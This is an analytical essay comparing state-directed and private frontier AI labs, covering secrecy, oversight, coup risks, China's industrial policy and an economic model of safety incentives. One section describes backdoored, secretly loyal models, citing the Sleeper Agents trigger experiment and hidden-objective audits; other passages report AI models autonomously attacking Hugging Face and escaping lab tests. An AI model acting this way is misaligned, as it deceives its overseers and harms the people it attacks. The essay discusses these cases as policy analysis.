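A lab can keep its model weights on a few guarded machines, but the methods behind them are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, according to a follow-up study by RAND. To protect its methods, a project has to restrict what its staff read, say and publish.

The labs' recent discoveries about encryption show the downside of this. Over the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this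 work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared that China might steal the research. The public heard nothing until December 2, when the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption.

There was a good reason to stay silent, because publishing a way to break encryption helps everyone who wants to break it. But foreign agencies are already storing encrypted data to read later, as the NSA warned. The NSA had recommended the upgrade for years, but every month that companies didn't know it had become urgent gave foreign agencies more data to store.

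Secrecy also made the danger hard to judge. The same week, Anthropic published a separate discovery about attacks that quantum computers might one day make on newer encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that an outside group that assesses such research examined it and found the threat largely hypothetical for now. Outsiders couldn't examine the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. An official wouldn't even name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed but could say only that it was "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

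### What outsiders can find out

| What outsiders want to know | Private lab | Classified project |
|---|---|---|
| What the best models can do | Anyone can test released models, but only chosen evaluators see internal ones | Only people with clearance can test them |
| Whether there has been an accident | The company or the victim can announce it, and California requires reports of serious ones | Officials decide whether to tell the public |
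| What worries the staff | Staff can talk to reporters, at some legal and financial risk | Staff can go to inspectors and Congress, but giving secrets to a reporter can be a crime |
| Who was at fault | Victims can sue and demand documents | The government can withhold secret evidence |

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). If the models had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face could still have announced the attack, but it might never have learned who was behind it. California's reporting law wouldn't have helped, because states generally can't regulate the federal government's operations.

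A worried engineer would also find it harder to raise concerns in a state-directed project. Under a 1998 law, staff of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for about three weeks past that deadline. A dissent panel like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help, but the public still wouldn't hear about the dispute.

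People who sue over a secret project may never see the evidence. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

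Private labs keep many secrets too. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, and it stopped only after the news site Vox reported the practice. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a more recent example. Outsiders learn what a lab chooses to publish, what the law requires it to report and what leaks.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would widen this. It would require labs to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop labs from picking the most lenient one. The law would also protect whistleblowers and impose fines for false statements.

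A state-owned lab doesn't have to be classified. An unclassified one could be more open than OpenAI is now, because federal agencies have to answer freedom of information requests and private companies don't. But governments usually want a state project because of its military importance, which is also a reason to classify it.

Private ownership doesn't guarantee openness about the government's role either. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and, at least on encryption, approves of how officials handled it. Those decisions may well have been justified. But a company would find it hard to complain in public about a wrongful rejection, and nobody outside could point out a wrongful approval. VandeHei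 also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models. It would therefore probably be the main safety checker for a classified project, even though it has an obvious interest in models that are good at breaking codes.

### How a small group could take power

RAND mostly assumes that the thief of a lab's model weights would be a foreign state, but warns that a lab will find it much harder to protect its weights from its own country's intelligence services. In a state project, the government would already have the weights.

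Dictators and coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and enough workers to keep the economy going. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do these people's jobs and so remove the protection that comes from their being able to refuse. The plotters wouldn't need to replace a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

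If a project had models that could plan, hack and design weapons better than any human team, and only its leaders could use them freely, those leaders would have the equivalent of an enormous skilled workforce that nobody else could match. Competition normally discourages labs from keeping their best models to themselves, because customers go to whoever sells the better product. A single project wouldn't face that pressure. The pressure is limited even now. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than their public ones.

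One of Forethought's remedies is to require a leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example of normal progress, the rivals would be just over a year behind, or just over six months if progress were twice as fast. But each buyer would hold another copy that spies could steal, so this protection against a coup would make theft easier.

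A plotter could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. The model might pass every test, pass its loyalty on to models it helped to train, and act only when the plotter was ready. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment supports only the claim that models can be trained to hide bad behaviour. A loyalty that had to work in thousands of unfamiliar situations would be much harder to build than this simple trigger.

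Finding a hidden loyalty takes skilled people with good access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. When there are several labs, many of the people able to do this work are outside any given lab and have reasons to expose a hidden loyalty in its models. In a single project, most of them would work for the organisation under suspicion. But rival labs can't inspect each other's weights today, so their experts can't do much about hidden loyalties unless the law gives outsiders access to the weights.

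Having several labs also means having several chief executives who might try to seize power, so adding projects could increase the risk as well as reduce it. A single project still seems more dangerous, because its leaders would control more computing power, have no domestic competitor and work closely with the president and the armed forces. Forethought suggests limiting such a project by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and by restricting its right to earn money, buy advertising or lobby. Unlike competition, these rules would depend on the leaders' cooperation, and Forethought worries that a project with enough power could ignore them.

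All of this is still a forecast. Nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and today's models couldn't keep control of a capital city. How seriously to take the danger depends mostly on how soon AI could replace soldiers and officials, and whether one group would have such AI well before everyone else.

### The democratic case for public ownership

Private labs already concentrate power in unelected people, such as the founders who hold most of the voting power at Anthropic. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty. He argues that a handful of owners control a technology that could wipe out white-collar jobs or possibly kill everyone, while most people have "no visibility into the labs" and can't tell whether warnings of these dangers are sincere.

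A year earlier, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, in his newsletter Forever Wars, similarly argued that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners claim, it is too important to leave with them, and only the state has enough power to take it away. It added that the technology relies on data the public generated. This is a better argument than Ackerman's complaint about an Anthropic-backed bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads those thresholds as permission to cause smaller harms, but a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make those harms legal.

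The strongest argument for state direction is that people should have a say over decisions that could change their lives this much, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a lab, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman. This argument works best for a project that answers to Congress and publishes what it does. It works badly for a secret project, because the public would own the models without knowing how officials were using them.

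A supporter of public ownership could still reject Ackerman's methods, because they make this problem worse. He wants the government to pay the owners nothing, although the Constitution requires compensation. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* suggests threatening to add judges to the Supreme Court, or adding them, to get around the ruling that stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills. Ackerman also counts on judges' reluctance to interfere when the government cites national security. A president who later misused the nationalised models would benefit from the same weakened courts.

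### Which checks would survive

Courts can restrain a company or a government, but someone has to sue and show harm. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages. That June, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked proof of another programme, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The leak allowed opponents to challenge that programme, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Private labs are easier to sue, but a lab can build several new models before a lawsuit ends.

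Congress can stop a state project by refusing to renew its budget, whereas restraining a private lab normally requires a new law and the president's signature. That budget power would weaken if the project could support itself by selling AI services, which is a good reason for Forethought's proposed limits on earning money. Secrecy weakens it too. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew about the NSA's collection of phone records before the leak but could only hint at it in public.

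Elections are slow compared with AI progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 13 times in one presidential term. Voters also need to know roughly what happened. They can punish a government that mishandles an open project, but under the NSA's secret reviews they can't tell which models the administration rejected or why. Elections do less to check a private lab, because voters can only choose politicians who promise to regulate it.

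Rival firms would be the clearest loss in a merger. Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American labs, so a chief executive who tried to use a model against the government would face rivals with models nearly as good. Rivals also give officials more than one source of information. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. With a single project, officials would have had to rely on its account alone. Rivals can do little, however, if a government misuses AI and has the power to force them all to cooperate.

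Staff can refuse to help under either model. Those at a private lab can resign and join a competitor, but staff of a single state-directed project would have no domestic competitor to join and could be prosecuted for publicly explaining why they left. However, American soldiers and civil servants swear an oath to the Constitution, which may lead them to refuse illegal orders.

Automation would weaken this check everywhere, because fewer people would be able to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check them for hidden loyalties. A state project could follow the same rule, but its leaders would also control the training. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer limits on what a model could do.

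## How China steers its AI companies

China has the world's largest working system of state direction in AI, yet private owners control most of its leading labs. The Cairo Review points out that Chinese officials seldom need to own a company because they have so many other ways to make it cooperate. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines the Chinese state as an investor in private AI firms, as their customer and as their regulator.

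### Who owns the labs

The figures below come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), in which a data company followed five independent labs' shareholders through Chinese company filings.

| Lab | Who controls it | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models | Its founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds |
| MiniMax | Its founder, through shares with extra votes | No figure |
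| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Eight shareholders who vote together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Unclear since it restructured in April 2026 | Shanghai state investors, size unknown |

Moonshot's share register shows no government owners, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies behind the funds that own part of the company. The largest is the national pension fund, with 7.4 percent, though a pension fund's money in a venture fund gives officials little say over research. The tech company Tencent has invested in five of these labs and its competitor Alibaba in three, and both are also building their own frontier models.

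Private companies have also dominated the wider industry since 2023, according to Qian's analysis in *China's AI Landscape* of more than 6,000 records from the government's register of generative AI models. State bodies mostly build specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers, or run chatbots for hospitals and banks.

The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. China is secretive about its military, so this lack of evidence doesn't prove much. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would consider nationalising a lab if, for example, the lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a war over Taiwan began. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

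### Plans and investment

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period that followed the "Go-Go Era", a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Chinese commentators asked why five years of planning had produced no such breakthrough (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

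Newer plans put more weight on using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, calls for both wider adoption and more domestic computing capacity, according to Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies*. Companies have moved in the same direction. Alibaba has put AI into its shopping, food delivery and office apps, and Qian finds that most leading developers build for particular commercial uses, with DeepSeek and Moonshot among the few that talk about AGI. But Alibaba had good commercial reasons to add AI to its apps anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the plans made.

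DeepSeek is the clearest case of a small state shareholding. The lab refused outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion. Commercial investors got no votes and can't sell their shares for five years. A national AI investment fund put in around $150 million, 2 percent of the total, but was the only outside investor to get voting rights and freedom to sell, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026).

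The fund can't outvote Liang, and no public evidence shows that it has changed DeepSeek's research. If CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) is right, the state didn't push DeepSeek into raising money either. Rivals such as ByteDance and Xiaomi were hiring away its researchers, and it needed a market valuation so that it could offer share options to those who remained. More state money arrived in the autumn, when the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom invested in the second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Even a tiny stake gives officials a formal say if DeepSeek ever resists them.

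### Subsidised computing and state laboratories

City governments compete to attract AI companies. Qian reports that dozens of them pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each model a company registers, and several offer vouchers for computing time. Between 2023 and 2025, one Shanghai district raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000), which is more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. These payments influence where companies settle and whether they register their models, which makes the number of registered models a poor measure of progress.

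Bank of America projected that China's capital spending on AI would total 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with the government paying up to 400 billion and internet companies about 172 billion, according to Meta-Guide. If the projection was right, the state was paying for most of the infrastructure while private companies built most of the models.

State laboratories play a smaller part in frontier AI. A few, including Shanghai AI Lab, build general-purpose models, but public research has probably mattered more as a source of companies. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It now answers to investors as well as officials, and its value rose about tenfold in roughly six months.

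### Registration before release

Since 2023, a company has had to register a generative AI model with regulators before offering it to the public. Registration usually takes two to five months. Only a few developers have filed again after updating a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry even though they were very different systems. An established lab can therefore usually release its next, more capable model without a new filing, while a new company has to wait before its first launch.

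The register also excludes military research, services abroad, and models that a company uses only internally. It would not have included the kind of model that escaped from American labs' tests in 2026, which the SAFE AI Act would cover.

### Chips, travel and exports

Officials can change companies' behaviour faster with private instructions than with published rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips then told their suppliers to stop work.

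Such pressure can delay a lab's work, as it did at DeepSeek. According to the Financial Times in August 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed its planned launch date. The officials' encouragement served the national goal of independence from American suppliers but set back the lab's own goals.

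Travel limits are equally informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The founder of one large start-up had already cancelled a trip to America on instructions from Beijing. Such limits help keep a lab's methods secret but also cut its researchers off from colleagues abroad.

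Beijing is now extending its control to what labs send abroad. In mid-2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the core technology of some models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

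Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for permission to operate overseas, according to state media reports cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas* (2026). Beijing had earlier forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reports that the internet regulator has also been investigating whether data from DeepSeek and Moonshot reached Anthropic.

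### How far behind the models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Zhipu model from June 2026 roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, and an earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The US government, which has an interest in the result, runs CAISI but not Epoch AI, and the two organizations' estimates are close.

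Other comparisons vary widely. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 percent, based on best LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, on a different index, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 and Moonshot's scored 47, a gap of 28 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag at up to nine months. New American models explain part of the difference, and the second index had recently changed its methods. Easier tests also make the gap between models look smaller than it is.

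The gap is particularly wide in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 could still do harm despite a lag of several months. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

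### What the subsidies bought

Studies of Chinese state investment reach mixed conclusions. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja et al., 2024) compares government and private venture funds. The government funds chose companies that looked weaker at the time, but those companies later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Officials may have spotted firms that private investors overlooked, or the firms may have grown because government contracts followed the investment.

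*Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, studied subsidies to companies on China's stock markets from 2007 to 2018. The subsidies didn't tend to go to more productive companies, and they didn't make the recipients more productive afterwards. The data cover many industries and end before the present AI boom, so they are better evidence about how Chinese officials hand out subsidies than about whether AI subsidies work.

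There has been plenty of waste. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many new AI data centres stood largely unused, and cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built capacity was idle. Local governments and inexperienced companies had rushed to build, often in places or with equipment that few customers wanted. China also has more than 1,100 large language models, whose developers are in a price war, and the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. The price war is good for users, but many of the local governments helping to fund the competition are short of money.

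Chip subsidies have produced both corruption and real factories. In 2022 investigators detained several people connected with the national chip investment fund. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former head of the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Yet Huawei now supplies AI chips that labs can use for much of their work, which might not have happened without years of state support. China's labs still depend on Nvidia, however.

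### Talent and American chip controls

DeepSeek's early success owes little to direct state funding. Liang's hedge fund paid for the lab until June 2026, well after the lab released R1, the model that shook world stock markets in January 2025. Foreign companies also helped train the people behind the industry. WireScreen found that 16 of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing. The state's indirect contribution was larger, because it paid for the universities where many of them studied.

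The state hasn't brought many researchers home. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of chips lets researchers test fewer ideas. Qian argues that China's abundant electricity doesn't make up for this, because a lab needs more than power to train a model.

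Computing power may explain most of the gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributed the smaller actual lead, about six and a half months, to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one (summarised in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress and credits changes to its model's design.

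These figures can't show that the state's contribution is small, because subsidies pay for some of the compute that Chinese labs have. Without subsidies, the American advantage might be 30 times instead of 16. American controls also shape what Beijing does. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that proposed the American race to AGI, links China's focus on open models and rapid adoption to both state support and limited access to chips.

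#### The November rule

US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but until recently they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres spread across the region to serve Chinese companies. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, now maintains that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

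A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with rentals directly. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if it knows the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of capacity, 750 of them would take

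4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 42 years,

to match the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2025. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough to run experiments or a modest service, but not to train a frontier model.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts using them for a Chinese customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

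Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, was already late, and one source told Reuters that the rule could push it into 2027. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). These are forecasts from unnamed people. American labs' efforts to block distillation also began to take effect at about the same time.

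The rule may help show how much state support can achieve. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips overseas, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have worked with Huawei to adapt their software to its chips. If DeepSeek can train a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips in 2027, the costly pressure to use them will look more sensible. If it can't, subsidies will have failed to make up for the chips that export controls block.

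### Whether the state has made the labs safer

Chinese regulation has made labs much stricter about what chatbots say in public but has done less about dangerous capabilities. Under the technical standard that regulators introduced for registration in 2024, a developer must test its model with at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list it should answer. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model that would help someone write a cyberattack on a power grid could still pass easily.

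CAISI's tests found weaknesses in the safeguards of two Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. Both labs publish their models' weights, so users can remove the safeguards.

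Some Chinese institutions take the more extreme risks seriously. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that should trigger stronger precautions and "red lines" that a model should never cross. These lines cover dangers including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A revised government framework that September also discussed loss of control. Neither document binds private labs, and METR's list of twelve developers with published safety frameworks includes no Chinese developers.

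Independent graders have marked Chinese labs even lower than American ones. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in July 2025. That December both got a D and Alibaba got a D−, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. Companies score higher on the index if they publish their own policies, and the institute acknowledged that this puts Chinese labs at a disadvantage because they rely more on government rules. Their reliance on those rules is a fair reason for some missing documents, but it doesn't excuse weak safeguards.

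Chinese AI companies show signs of more caution in 2026, though it isn't clear that the state caused it. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model for hacking risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use their best hacking models. The state-founded World Internet Conference visited Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other members and reported that they had built safety checks into every stage from training to release (*Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)), but this is weak evidence because the conference was praising its own members.

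The Commerce Ministry says the proposed export controls would also prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the controls would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet. Those exemptions fit the goal of protecting the industry's secrets and sales better than the goal of preventing foreigners from misusing the models.

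### What a democracy could copy

| Instrument | What a democracy could copy | What depends on one-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| National plans | Adoption targets and long-term research funding | Keeping the same priorities without having to win elections |
| Investment funds and small stakes | Minority stakes on published terms | Influence over a company beyond what the shares allow |
| Subsidised computing | Vouchers and cheaper power | Very little |
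| State laboratories | Public research that private labs can use | Very little |
| Registration | Tests before release, with deadlines and appeals | Political censorship |
| Pressure over chips | Published import rules and subsidies for local chips | Private orders that companies dare not refuse |
| Travel limits | Conditions for staff who agree to handle secrets | Telling people to stay at home without a law or a hearing |

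China's controls on chips and travel changed companies' behaviour fastest, and they are the hardest for a democracy to copy. They work because a Chinese company has no realistic way to fight an instruction in court or in the press. In the United States, Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court and in the press, and won one of its two court cases.

The difference is one of degree, since American officials have also used private pressure, as they did over GPT-5.6. But a government that copied only the lawful parts of China's system would get the subsidies, the laboratories and the register, and would still need another way to compel an unwilling lab.

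Even Beijing has reason to be careful with its power, because it needs engineers who could work elsewhere. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing's main risk is steering so heavily that it drives them away or slows their experiments. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips is a small example of slowed experiments.

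## Which institutions the state model needs

Chinese officials can make a lab change the chips it uses or keep its founder in the country, but that power has done little to make the country's models less dangerous. State control makes AI safer only if the government wants safety and can tell whether it is getting it. Economists and political scientists studied both problems, mostly in prisons, steel, computers and nuclear power, long before anyone proposed a state project for AI.

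### The part a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to run it. If a contract could cover every situation, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could demand the same service either way. Real contracts leave some situations out, and whoever owns the facility decides what happens in those.

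The main example is prisons. A company called ESMOR ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey under a contract that listed the types of workers it should hire. Those terms still allowed it to hire guards who had previously watched goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Accreditation standards did little to close such gaps, since they usually required a prison to have a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy should contain. Auditors of AI labs could likewise check only that a lab has a safety framework and follows it.

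In the theory, a manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cost-cutting effort, e, saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), in ways the contract doesn't rule out. Quality effort, i, produces an improvement worth B(i) after its own costs. In a frontier lab, cost-cutting might mean launching a model sooner, with fewer staff and shorter tests. Then b(e) is the safety lost, and B(i) is the value of a better model or a better way to control one.

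Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly 1. If c′(e) is the saving from that last unit, and b′ and B′ mean the same for harm and improvement, the conditions are:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | B′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½B′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)B′(i) = 1 |

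The government can't stop a change that the contract allows, so a private owner keeps the whole saving from cutting costs, doesn't count the harm, and therefore cuts too much. To earn anything from an improvement, the owner has to negotiate a new price with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The two bargain over the saving minus the harm, so the manager has a reason to care about quality. But the government could replace the manager and still get part of the gain. Only a share λ (lambda) of the gain depends on this particular manager, who gets half of that share. A public manager therefore puts less effort into both kinds of change.

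### An example with safety

Suppose that safety is the quality nobody can write into the contract. The functions in this illustration are invented:

c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = t × 4√e, B(i) = 4√i, and λ = ½.

The public manager then gets a quarter of any gain. The number t is the value of the safety lost for each dollar saved, so if t is 0.5, saving a dollar reduces safety by 50 cents' worth.

In a private lab, the last unit of cost-cutting saves 2/√e, which equals 1 when e is 4. The lab saves 8 and destroys 8t of safety. It sets i at 1, which produces an improvement worth 4. After subtracting the 5 units of effort, the total value to society is

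8 − 8t + 4 − 5 = 7 − 8t.

The public manager stops much earlier, at e = (1 − t)²/4 and i = ¼. The savings minus the harm come to 2(1 − t)², and the improvement is worth 2. After subtracting effort, the total is

1.75(1 − t)² + 1.75.

| Safety lost per unit saved (t) | Private lab | Public lab | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.40 | 2.87 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.19 | 5.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 4.16 |
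| 1.0 | −1.00 | 1.75 | 4.00 |

Public ownership does better than the private lab once t exceeds about 0.63, but only because the private lab does so badly. Even then, public ownership achieves less than half of what is possible.

Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the savings, which keeps t at 1 or below. That is reasonable for prisons but probably not for frontier AI, where skipping a test might save a few million dollars and contribute to a disaster costing trillions. If t were above 1, a public manager who was held accountable for the harm would stop cutting costs, and the public total would stay at 1.75. The private total would keep falling as t rose, reaching −9 when t is 2.

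A law might fix the private lab's incentives without changing its owner. If the lab had to pay for half the safety it destroyed, the total would be 7 − 8t + 3t², which is higher than the total under public ownership at every t up to 1. But a court would need proof of how much safety the lab had destroyed, and the theory assumes that nobody can provide it. A lab also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The economic case for public ownership is therefore strongest for dangers that are both very large and very hard to measure in advance.

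The theory also treats the government as the only customer. When buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, private companies have good reasons to maintain it. Hart and colleagues doubt this incentive works well for health care, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on care. Customers of AI labs are no better able to judge the worst risks.

### A state that wants something else

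These results assume that the government values safety as much as the public does. Suppose instead that it mainly wants to beat China, so it pays its manager the full value of every saving and ignores the safety lost. The manager then cuts costs as much as a private owner would, but still has less reason to make improvements. The total is 5.75 − 8t, which is worse than the total under private ownership at every value of t.

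That could plausibly happen. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model in its dispute with Anthropic. In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He may change his mind, and another president will eventually replace him, so a project that depends on one person's views has no stable safety goal.

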